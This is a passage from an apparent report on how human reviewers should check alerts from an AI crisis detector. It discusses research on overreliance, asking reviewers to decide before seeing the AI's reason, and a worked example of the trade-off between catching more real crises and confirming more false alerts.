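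Having reviewers decide before they see the detector's reason can also help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that designs that made people think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's, reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. People liked the most effective designs least, so an operator who asks reviewers which screen they prefer may choose a less effective one. In urgent cases, the reviewer can read the linked messages and choose a code before seeing the detector's, which adds only a few seconds.

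None of these experiments tested people who review crisis alerts for a living, so the operator should run its own. It can include a reason with half of the planted cases and omit it from the rest. Suppose the reasons raise the share of real crises that reviewers confirm from 90% to 95%, but also raise the share of false alerts they confirm from 18% to 30%. With 1,350 correct and 9,985 false alerts a week, reviewers would recognise about 70 more people in crisis and wrongly identify about 1,200 more users as being in crisis. That might be acceptable if confirmation leads to a helpline message, but not if it leads to a call to the user's family.
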